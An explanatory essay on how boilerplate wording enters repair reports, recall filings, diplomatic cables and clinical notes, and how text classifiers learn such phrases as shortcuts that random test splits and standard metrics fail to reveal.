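# Boilerplate phrases in training text: how they enter records, how text classifiers learn them as shortcuts, and how they distort evaluation

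## Records, labels and test scores: the background

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies, hospitals and government agencies train classifiers on records they already hold, which are full of boilerplate, wording repeated from one document to the next through templates or habit. Suppose an electronics firm trains a classifier to sort its repair reports by fault, either power supply or display. The classifier scores well on reports it wasn't trained on. Then the firm's second workshop adopts the first one's report template, and display faults start turning up in the power-supply queue. The classifier had learned to associate the closing sentence of the template with power-supply faults, because the first workshop did most of those repairs, and had learned very little about power supplies themselves.

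The firm and its workshops are invented, and so are these figures:

| | Power-supply faults | Display faults | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop A | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Workshop B | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Both | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Every report from workshop A ends with the sentence "Unit inspected and tested in accordance with the manual", and no report from workshop B does. A rule that labels a report "power supply" if it contains this sentence and "display" if it doesn't is right for 800 of the 1,000 reports (480 power supply and 320 display), without using any words about the fault. Once workshop B prints the sentence too, the same rule labels all 1,000 reports "power supply" and is right for 560.

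*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based much of its prediction on each hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

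### Cases, records and labels

A case is the real event or object to classify, such as a repair or a recall. A record is an account of a case that a particular person or system wrote for a particular purpose. Many cases have several records. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) studied 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display unit at GE Aerospace, each with a customer's complaint, a technician's report and a note of the repair action. In their illustration, the customer writes "Display blanks intermittently in flight", the technician traces the fault to the processor assembly, and the repair note states that the shop replaced it. A classifier has no access to the display unit itself, only to whichever of these texts someone gives it.

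A label is the class people judge a case to belong to, and developers train and score the classifier against it. GE's labels came from records of the parts the shop replaced, not from the text. For American vehicle recalls, which Ihshaish and colleagues also studied, the road-safety regulator NHTSA assigns the component class after its own analysis of the manufacturer's report. Both kinds of label can be wrong, since a technician may replace a sound part along with a faulty one, and NHTSA acknowledges some subjectivity in its coding.

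Provenance means where a record comes from: its author, site, template and date, and the route by which it entered the dataset. In the workshop example, the closing sentence fully reveals the record's provenance. It helps predict the fault only because it shows which workshop the record comes from, and four in five of workshop A's repairs concern power supplies.

A boilerplate phrase is wording that recurs nearly unchanged across many records because of a template, a rule, copying or habit. It may be a few words long or fill an entire field. Recall filings, for example, have a field for the safety consequence of the defect. In 39% of the 16,626 recall campaigns that Ihshaish and colleagues collected, the text in this field was identical to another campaign's. Some boilerplate is useful to a classifier, since a stock sentence about fire could well point towards the fuel system. Workshop A's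 closing sentence is uninformative because it adds nothing about the fault once the reader knows which workshop wrote the report.

### A weighted word count and a fine-tuned transformer

The simplest classifiers in common use are based on weighted word counts. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) turns each record into a row of numbers, one for each word in the collection's vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in that record, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer records. In *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the default factor is ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1, where n is the number of records and d is the number that contain the word. Adding 1 to both n and d has the same effect as adding a record that contains every word once, and it prevents division by zero. If "accordance"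 occurs only in workshop A's closing sentence, it appears in 600 of the 1,000 reports and gets a factor of about 1.5, while a word that occurs in ten reports gets about 5.5. TF-IDF therefore reduces the relative weight of common phrases, but it doesn't use the labels, and the next step can make up for a small input with a large weight.

That step is logistic regression, as described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ (here, each TF-IDF number) by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b to get z, and converts z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the probability is above 0.5, the classifier labels the record a power-supply fault; otherwise, it labels it a display fault. Training starts with every weight at zero. After each labelled record, it adds a small multiple of (y − ŷ)xᵢ to each weight, where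 y is 1 for a power-supply fault and 0 for a display fault, and ŷ is the probability given by the current weights. A word that is absent from the record has xᵢ = 0, so its weight doesn't change. One advantage of this method is that anyone can print the final weights in order of size and check whether "accordance" is near the top.

A fine-tuned transformer provides no such list. A transformer is a neural network that computes a vector, or string of numbers, for each piece of a text, taking into account all the pieces around it. The best-known one for classification is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, needs no labels. They picked 15% of the word pieces in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of the picked pieces, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context. They also trained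 it to judge whether one passage really followed another.

Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task. Devlin and colleagues put a marker in front of every text, and the network's final vector for that marker represents the whole text. A new output layer converts the vector into one probability per class, and training on labelled records adjusts this layer and the whole pretrained network together. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and a vector 768 numbers long, so sorting reports into two faults adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights. Unlike a plain word count, the network can use word order and context. But if one closing sentence separates the classes well, nothing in this procedure prevents the network from relying on it.

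Some users now skip training and prompt a large language model to assign the class. Jurafsky and Martin describe this option, but in 2025 they still called training on labelled examples the most common way to build a classifier.

### The random split

To test whether a classifier works on records outside its training data, developers hold some records back. They usually split the collection at random, train on one part and test on the rest. Ihshaish and colleagues used 80% for training and 20% for testing, a typical ratio, and split the records before any other processing so that the test records could not influence the vocabulary. For the recall filings, they also kept campaigns with identical texts on the same side, so that split was not purely random. Many developers also set aside a development set for choosing between versions of a model, and don't use the test set until the end.

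A random split is good at exposing memorisation, because a classifier that has only stored its training records will do badly on new ones. The split doesn't expose reliance on the workshop sentence, because shuffling spreads each workshop's reports evenly across the training and test sets. Out of 200 test reports, about 120 should come from workshop A, 96 of them on power supplies, and about 80 from workshop B, 64 of them on displays. The closing-sentence rule gets 160 of the 200 right, the same 80% as before.

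In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions and ignored the shapes themselves. They describe the first test set as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generated and sampled the training and test pictures. An i.i.d. test can't show whether the network learned a rule about shape or one about position, because both rules give the right answer on every picture in the test. They call a rule that passes an i.i.d. test but fails outside it a shortcut.

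### What the scores measure

All the usual scores start from a count of records by the class the classifier assigned and the correct class. Accuracy is the share of records it got right. This should be compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most common class. For the two workshops, that baseline is 56%. Where one class dominates, accuracy is almost uninformative. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

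Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. Precision is the share of records assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of records belonging to the class that the classifier found. For power supplies, the closing-sentence rule has a precision of 480/600 = 0.80 and a recall of 480/560 = 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. F1 is 0.83 for power supplies and 0.76 for displays.

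Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. People prefer it for lopsided data such as the GE repairs, where always guessing the most common of the four classes gives an accuracy of 43% but a macro-F1 of only 0.15. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. For the workshops, they agree to within 0.002. Below, macro-F1 always means the average of the class F1 scores.

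The remaining two scores need a class to treat as positive, say power supply, and they measure how well the classifier ranks records by probability, with no fixed cut-off. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive record scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count half, so pure guessing gets 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values found by setting the cut-off at each positive record's score in turn. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) formally derives this interpretation for the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision depends on how common the positive class is, and ROC-AUC does not. The two can therefore differ widely when positives are rare, and *Metrics reloaded* has an example in which ROC-AUC is 0.95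 and average precision is 0.32.

On the 1,000 workshop reports, the closing-sentence rule compares with the majority-class guess as follows.

| Score | Closing-sentence rule | Always "power supply" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The rule beats the guess on all four scores. Changing the metric will not reveal the shortcut, because every score is calculated from the same reports, and in those reports the sentence is associated with the fault.

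### How the problem came to light

Much of the early evidence that text classifiers learn shortcuts came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the largest datasets, and they tended to use words such as "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple word-count classifier only the hypothesis, and it chose the right class for 67% of SNLI, the Stanford dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets and beat the most common class on six. In 2020, Geirhos and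 colleagues grouped such findings with similar ones from image recognition as shortcut learning. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "nobody" and "never" are still among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI.

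*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a pair of a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. The workshop sentence meets this definition, since the probability of a power-supply fault is 0.80 when the sentence is present and 0.56 overall. The word "fuse" would presumably meet it too, although it is a legitimate clue to the fault. Telling the two apart therefore requires a judgement that the formula can't supply. Ravuru and Srivastava first use a language model for this, prompting it for surface patterns that the task does not logically require.

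## When a boilerplate phrase counts as uninformative

A phrase can be uninformative in a statistical, a conditional or a causal sense. A phone number at the foot of every letter is uninformative in all three, but workshop A's closing sentence, like many phrases in real records, is uninformative in some senses and not in others. Researchers seldom spell out which sense they mean. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on the causal definition of a spurious correlation, the usual one in statistics. Far more papers used a looser standard, and some used several. The objection was that the correlation fails on new data in 126 papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 104, that it is harmful in 80, and that a person wouldn't use it in 53.

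### Counting information in bits

The statistical sense needs only counts. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has exactly one bit of it. For a label with two classes, of probability p and 1 − p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Power-supply faults make up 56% of the two workshops' 1,000 reports, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits, nearly a coin toss. Now suppose someone checks whether a report contains the closing sentence. If it does, the chance of a power-supply fault is 80%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The formula gives 0.72 bits in both cases, so 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The reduction is the mutual information between the phrase B and the label Y:

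I(B;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) ≈ 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27 bits.

A phrase is uninformative in the statistical sense if I(B;Y) = 0, which happens only when each class makes up the same share of the records with the phrase as of those without it. The closing sentence is informative by this standard, since it removes over a quarter of the uncertainty about the fault.

But the figure depends on the collection as much as on the sentence. Once workshop B adopts the template, the sentence is in all 1,000 reports and I(B;Y) falls to zero, although its wording hasn't changed. A high figure also doesn't show that a phrase is a genuine clue. Suppose the word "fuse", which is a genuine clue, appears in half of the power-supply reports and 5% of the display reports at each workshop. It then carries 0.20 bits, less than the closing sentence did before workshop B adopted the template.

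### Setting the source aside

In the conditional sense, a phrase is uninformative if it adds nothing for a reader who already knows the record's provenance, that is, if I(B;Y | provenance) = 0. For the two workshops, this quantity is the average of the mutual information within each workshop's reports, weighted by the number of reports. Within each workshop, the closing sentence appears in every report or in none, so it can't help distinguish one fault from the other, though the word "fuse" still can.

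| Phrase | Bits about the fault | Bits once the workshop is known |
|---|---|---|
| Closing sentence, in workshop A's reports only | 0.27 | 0 |
| Closing sentence, in both workshops' reports | 0 | 0 |
| "Fuse" | 0.20 | 0.13 |

This is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by empty boilerplate, and "uninformative" without qualification has this sense below.

This criterion still has gaps. The closing sentence automatically scores zero because it never varies within a workshop, so we can't tell from the reports what it would mean if workshop A's technicians printed it after only some repairs. If a workshop repaired only power supplies, every word in its reports would score zero, even "fuse", because the workshop alone would determine the label. Provenance also has no natural limit. If it includes the author, template, date and serial number, each record has a unique provenance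 and no phrase can add anything, so someone has to decide which facts about the source to hold fixed.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) separate the part of a text that the source influences from the part that it doesn't. They call the link between source and label "purely spurious" if the source and the uninfluenced part together make the rest of the text redundant for predicting the label. For workshop A, the uninfluenced part would be the description of the fault, and the closing sentence would be redundant.

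### Changing the phrase

In the causal sense, a phrase is uninformative if changing it would not change the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, split this idea into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with both the phrase and the label, the label would change if the phrase were replaced with another that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the phrase would produce the label. In a film review, both probabilities are zero for the word "Titanic". "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it often reverses the verdict, but a low probability of sufficiency. A good classifier therefore has to use "not", but never by itself. They call any feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency is below one, and admit that this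 may cover every feature in language.

The causal test fails if applied literally to repairs. GE's labels came from records of replaced parts, so deleting "fuse" from a report would not change the label, and neither would deleting the closing sentence. The fault came first, and then the technician wrote about it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) offers a rule of thumb that whichever of the text and label came first is usually the cause, if someone produced the other from it. The order is reversed for American recalls, where the manufacturer's report comes first.

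When the label comes first, we have to reverse the question and ask whether a different fault would have changed the phrase. It usually would have changed "fuse", but not the closing sentence, because workshop A prints that sentence whatever the fault.

Nobody can directly observe whether a phrase is informative, because each repair has one fault and one report. But people seem to agree about it, at least for ordinary words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) called a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. By that standard, "wonderful" is genuine in a film review and "Spielberg" is not. Their two annotators had about 96% agreement, and most of their disagreements were due to slang and abbreviations. The disagreement over abbreviations is a little worrying for repair reports and clinical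 notes, which are full of them.

### Four kinds of phrase

With one practical question added, whether the phrase will be there when someone uses the classifier, the three senses separate four kinds of boilerplate.

| Kind of phrase | Predicts the label in the collection? | Still predicts it within one source? | Would a different label go with a different phrase? | Present in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
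| Independent filler | No | No | No | Yes |
| Provenance mark | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the link may have changed |
| Label leakage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stock answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recall letters contain plenty of independent filler. According to NHTSA's *What does it mean when a manufacturer initiates a safety recall*, every notification letter gives the agency's address and toll-free number, and a phrase that is in every letter has no mutual information with anything. But a small mistake can make filler informative. Scamp Trailers' *NHTSA Notification Statement*, a stock notice about reporting defects, tells owners to notify "ABC Manufacturing Inc.", presumably a placeholder that nobody replaced. In a collection of notices from many firms, that name would identify the notices copied from the template without editing.

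Diplomatic cables have stronger provenance marks. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, analysed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and found that sender and recipient alone were enough to identify 95% of the restricted ones, although a third of the cables identified this way were false alarms. The names show where a cable came from, not what it is about, and some senders, such as an arms-control delegation and the embassy in Cairo, sent unusually high shares of secret cables. Whether using the names counts as a shortcut depends on the job. Souza and his co-authors had in mind a system that would suggest a classification before a cable goes out, and that system could reasonably use the sender. For a program that has to judge whether the text itself is sensitive, the sender is a shortcut, because the program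 can use it to predict the label without assessing the text.

Label leakage is common in cables too. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) found the classification label in the body of the cables in three forms: letter codes such as (C) or (S) at the start of a paragraph, sentences such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and repeated distribution notices. A word-count classifier scored 99% on the raw cables and 86% on their cleaned collection. They kept words about secrecy that were part of a cable's subject, as in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements.

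*Automated Big Text Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2016) tied label and marking even more closely by labelling each cable with the highest marking on any of its paragraphs, so changing that marking changes the label. Leaked markings are therefore informative in the statistical, conditional and causal senses. The objection to using them is that they aren't available when an official wants help deciding how to classify a draft, because the draft has no markings yet.

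Stock answers are just as repetitive but legitimate. A radiologist may end every report on a normal chest X-ray with "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", and readers learn from it that the scan was normal. Similarly, Ihshaish and colleagues note that in recall filings the component's name can appear word for word in any of the three narrative fields, which are short, with medians of 41, 19 and 35 tokens (words or pieces of words). Since this text comes before the label, a classifier that picks up the name is using real evidence. Because matching names alone could classify many filings correctly, Ihshaish and colleagues also tested classifiers with the class vocabulary masked.

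The radiologist's sentence can become leakage if the classifier is used for a different task. A hospital can rely on the sentence to sort finished reports, but not to predict abnormal scans from referral notes, because the radiologist hasn't written it yet. Including the final reports in the training set would give the classifier information it won't have when it makes predictions.

### Phrases that report missing information

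Technicians write "no fault found" in a repair report when they can't reproduce the complaint. Entries in public lists of software vulnerabilities use the phrase "unspecified vectors" when the source hasn't explained how an attack works. Neither phrase describes the problem, but either may still help to classify it.

The meaning of "no fault found" depends largely on the classes. If "no fault" is one of them, the phrase is a stock answer. If the only classes are power supply and display, the phrase may still point to an intermittent fault, which may be more common in one of the two components. Or perhaps the phrase is a provenance mark, because one workshop lacks the equipment to reproduce faults and happens to receive more displays. Comparing reports within each workshop helps to identify this last case, because the link between the phrase and the component should then disappear.

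The same comparison works for "unspecified vectors". Some vendors disclose less than others, and their products have different weaknesses, so the phrase may predict the type of flaw only because it indicates the vendor. If it still predicts the type among a single vendor's entries, that vendor may be withholding details about particular kinds of flaw, in which case the missing detail is evidence of the type.

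For 128,026 of Souza's cables, all of which the archivists had meant to keep, the database has metadata but only an error message such as "TELEGRAM TEXT FOR THIS SEGMENT IS UNAVAILABLE" in place of the text. The text is missing for 22% of the cables marked Secret and for 6.5% of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. The error message is therefore informative in the statistical sense, because it makes the odds that a cable is Secret rather than in one of those two lower classes about 3.4 times as high.

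Whether the message is informative in the causal sense depends on why the texts are missing. According to the National Archives, the State Department lost some of them while moving data between systems, and people deliberately deleted others. If the migration happened to lose batches with many secret cables, the message is a provenance mark. If officials deleted cables because they were sensitive, secrecy produced the message. Souza and colleagues observe that most of the gaps fall in 1975–76, around some of Henry Kissinger's most controversial actions as secretary of state, and that the gaps end with his term, but they say the data can't establish a motive. They excluded cables without text from their classifier.

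### The case against every single-word correlation

All of this assumes that some phrases are good evidence on their own. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject that assumption for tasks meant to test language understanding. Their argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of a text comes from combining many pieces, and each piece alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole.
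2. Context can cancel or reverse what any word suggests. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it also turns up in negated and sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.
3. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore give no credit for single words. With two classes, p(y | xᵢ) should be 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Gardner and his co-authors call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.
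4. If a word does predict the label, the link must come from how people chose, wrote or collected the texts, and a model that uses it has learned about those habits instead of about language.

They conclude that all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious, "amazing" for favourable reviews no less than "cat" for contradictions in SNLI.

To show how such links arise, they model human bias as selective rejection. Somebody draws examples from a balanced population and, whenever a certain feature occurs with label 0, throws the example away with probability r and draws again. Among examples with the feature, all of those with label 1 survive and a fraction 1 − r of those with label 0 do. The share with label 1 is then

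1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With no rejection this is 0.5. With r = 0.75 it is 0.8, the share of power-supply faults among the reports with the closing sentence. This is equivalent to starting with equal numbers of both faults and throwing away three in every four display reports. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.8 but makes the imbalance easier to detect, for example with the z-statistic that Gardner and his co-authors propose.

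They make two concessions that matter for records. They agree that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. In a footnote on grammar, they also accept that some strong correlations aren't artifacts. One of their tasks is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In English, a phrase with "of" after the verb "have" almost always belongs to the noun, so that correlation reflects the language itself.

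Their condition also covers only one feature at a time, as *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) points out. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced word by word. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, every word in a boilerplate sentence could be balanced while the sentence as a whole is not, so anyone checking a collection has to treat whole phrases as features.

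### Eisenstein's toy grammar

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a correlation can be harmless, and that identifying the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with favourable reviews, but we can imagine a reviewer who doesn't like pizza much more easily than one who uses "amazing" as a criticism.

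Eisenstein makes the difference precise with artificial sentences in three parts: a food (X₁), a linking verb that may be negated (X₂) and an adjective phrase (X₃), as in "The pizza | was not | too greasy". In the causal model, the verb and the adjective phrase together determine the sentiment Y. The food determines only what the review is about, so replacing pizza with sushi never changes the sentiment.

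A grammar with probabilities then generates the sentences, and three numbers control it. The first, α, links foods to opinions. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. The other two control negation. β₊ is the chance that praise is direct ("was delicious") and not negated ("wasn't disappointing"), and β₋ is the chance that criticism is direct ("was disappointing") and not negated ("wasn't delicious"). Three conditions produce correlations with sentiment:

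- If α ≠ 0, the food predicts the sentiment.
- If β₊ ≠ β₋, the linking verb predicts it, because people negate more often in one kind of review than in the other.
- If β₊ ≠ 1 − β₋, the adjective predicts it, because favourable adjectives are more common in one kind of review than in the other.

All three correlations vanish only when α = 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are one half. Reviewers would have to phrase half of their praise like "wasn't disappointing". If they speak directly 90% of the time in both kinds of review, a review with a favourable adjective is positive 90% of the time, even if no annotator is biased. A bigger grammar adds more such conditions, so real datasets will almost never meet Gardner's standard.

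The food can predict the sentiment without affecting it. The verb and adjective do affect the sentiment, but when β₊ and β₋ are both one half, neither predicts it alone, although together they determine it. Eisenstein also argues that the food correlation is fragile. A different group of reviewers could easily reverse the sign of α, but "delicious" would still be praise.

### Boilerplate on each account

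Workshop A's closing sentence is like "pizza" in the toy grammar. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are favourable, just as 80% of workshop A's repairs concern power supplies, and both links last only as long as the pairings do. "Fuse" is more like "delicious". Gardner's condition would rule out both the closing sentence and "fuse". That is too strict for a firm that only wants its reports in the right queue, because a classifier that couldn't use "fuse" would be worse at sorting them.

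The second step of Gardner's argument also applies poorly to boilerplate. Organisations standardise wording so that it means the same thing every time, so a fixed phrase, unlike "amazing", can often determine a label by itself. Nobody writes the radiologist's normal-scan sentence sarcastically. There are exceptions, such as a technician who writes "no fault found" after the first test and then finds the fault on the second.

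Gardner's approach is better for finding suspect phrases because it requires only counts. Eisenstein's requires someone who knows how the texts were produced, and for an old collection there may be no such person. The SNLI words most strongly associated with the neutral class (neither entailment nor contradiction) were "for" and "to", which hardly anyone would have thought to check. A sentence about following the manual is just as easy to overlook. Gardner's point about sample size also applies to the workshops, since another 10,000 reports from the same two would not remove the link.

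Neither account addresses leakage. By Gardner's standard, a secrecy marking is just one of thousands of forbidden correlations, and in a causal model it may be a legitimate cause of the label. The toy grammar also assumes that the text causes the label. Eisenstein acknowledges that this is often debatable, and in repair records the label causes the text.

The kind of phrase also determines how to test a classifier that may depend on it. If a phrase is uninformative, deleting it shouldn't change the prediction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. The test is wrong for a stock answer, or for "no fault found" where that phrase is real evidence, because deleting the phrase may rightly change the prediction. Joshi and colleagues explain that the tester then needs texts with the same cue but different labels, which inevitably differ in other ways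 too. They tested RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on two such sets to see whether it predicted entailment merely because two sentences shared most of their words. On pairs that shared the words but had no entailment, it was right 56% of the time in one set and 94% in the other.

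## How boilerplate enters records and becomes tied to labels

Repeated wording usually enters records because it saves time or satisfies a rule. It becomes tied to a label only if the way people wrote or gathered the records makes the two occur together, as workshop A's mix of repairs did. Both steps are easiest to follow in clinical notes, where hospital software logs how each character was entered, and in public lists of software vulnerabilities, where one of the largest issuers has published the script that adds its boilerplate.

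### Templates and copied text

Clinicians at US Veterans Affairs hospitals can build notes from templates. South, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, describe templates with fixed headings, long symptom checklists, and headers that the system fills with the patient's name, medications, vital signs and laboratory results. Individual clinicians, departments and hospitals can adapt the templates, so the headings may reveal who wrote a note and where.

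A checklist also puts the names of symptoms into the notes of patients who don't have them. In one example from South and colleagues, "Diarrhea" follows a pair of square brackets, and only the X between the brackets shows that the patient has it. A classifier that counts words and ignores brackets will find "diarrhea" in every note that uses this template. In another example, nothing follows the words "colon screening", so the clinician may have skipped the item or meant that there was no screening.

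Copying forward means reusing text from an earlier note, often the previous day's. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes by residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text copied from another author. The copied text had at least one error in 86% of the notes. For example, one note included the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours.

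*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* attributes 45.9% of duplicate text to a different author's note, so a copied paragraph is weak evidence of who wrote the note. It is much better evidence of which patient the note describes, because copying forward mostly repeats text within one patient's notes, whereas a template repeats a phrase across many patients. If the label is a long-term diagnosis, every copy in one patient's notes has the same label.

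### How much of a note the author types

The best-known figures come from *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), a letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* about 23,630 inpatient notes by 460 clinicians. According to a summary by ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, clinicians typed 18% of the text in a typical note, copied 46% and imported 36%. A conference abstract by the same authors, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, covers the same number of notes and reports the same typed share, but 50% copied and 33% imported.

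According to the abstract, the notes came from eight months of general medicine at one academic hospital, whose record system, Epic, counts the typed, copied and imported characters in each note. Copied text may come from the clinician's previous note or from another document, such as an imaging report. Imported text includes template wording and values that the system fetches, such as the day's vital signs or a new blood result. The 82% that authors didn't type is therefore not all boilerplate. Typed text can also be boilerplate, since a clinician can type the same stock sentence every morning.

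In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured repetition by comparing each note with the last one the same author had written about the same patient, and calculating the share of words that appeared in exactly the same order in both. The median share rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while the median note length grew from 401 to 642 words. They could compare only 1.05 million of their 2.7 million notes, because the others had no suitable predecessor. The excluded notes include those from first visits, so repetition across all the notes was probably lower.

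Their measure doesn't depend on how the repeated words got there. They also had Epic's character counts for 2017 and 2018. In 2018, 14.7% of the text was copied and 55.9% came from templates. Much of the repetition must therefore have come from templates that put the same text into each visit's note.

Grattan and colleagues applied the same kind of count to 60,127 intensive-care notes from 2017 to 2022. Their typed share includes dictation.

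| Notes | Typed | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient general medicine, published 2017 | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Outpatient, 46 specialties, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Intensive care, residents, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, senior doctors, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% |

The residents' copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while their typed share fell from 18% to 9%. The senior doctors' copied share didn't change. Rule and colleagues also found that trainees' notes were 26% longer than other doctors' but 7 percentage points less repetitive, and that notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that the author had joined the hospital. A classifier could therefore learn something about the author's rank and the date from the amount of boilerplate alone.

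### AI-drafted notes

Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. In one Spanish hospital network, use rose from 2.7% of outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. Scribes seem to reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from 14 American emergency departments and found copied text in 9.4% of notes written with a scribe and 18.3% of notes written without one.

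Wording can stay uniform even when less text is copied, because a language model tends to produce its own recurring patterns. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), notes rephrased by models had longer sentences and a different vocabulary than the originals, and the size of the shift varied from model to model. A hospital that changes its model supplier may therefore suddenly change the style of its notes.

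How much of that style survives depends on the clinicians who edit the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared 35,439 drafts with the final notes and found that the final notes had 29% fewer clinical terms and 28% fewer lay terms. But in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study of 248 notes, clinicians deleted only 5% of the drafted words and mostly added their own. Findings on length also conflict. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* associates scribes with notes that are 690 characters shorter, while *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review, cites an increase of 542 characters.

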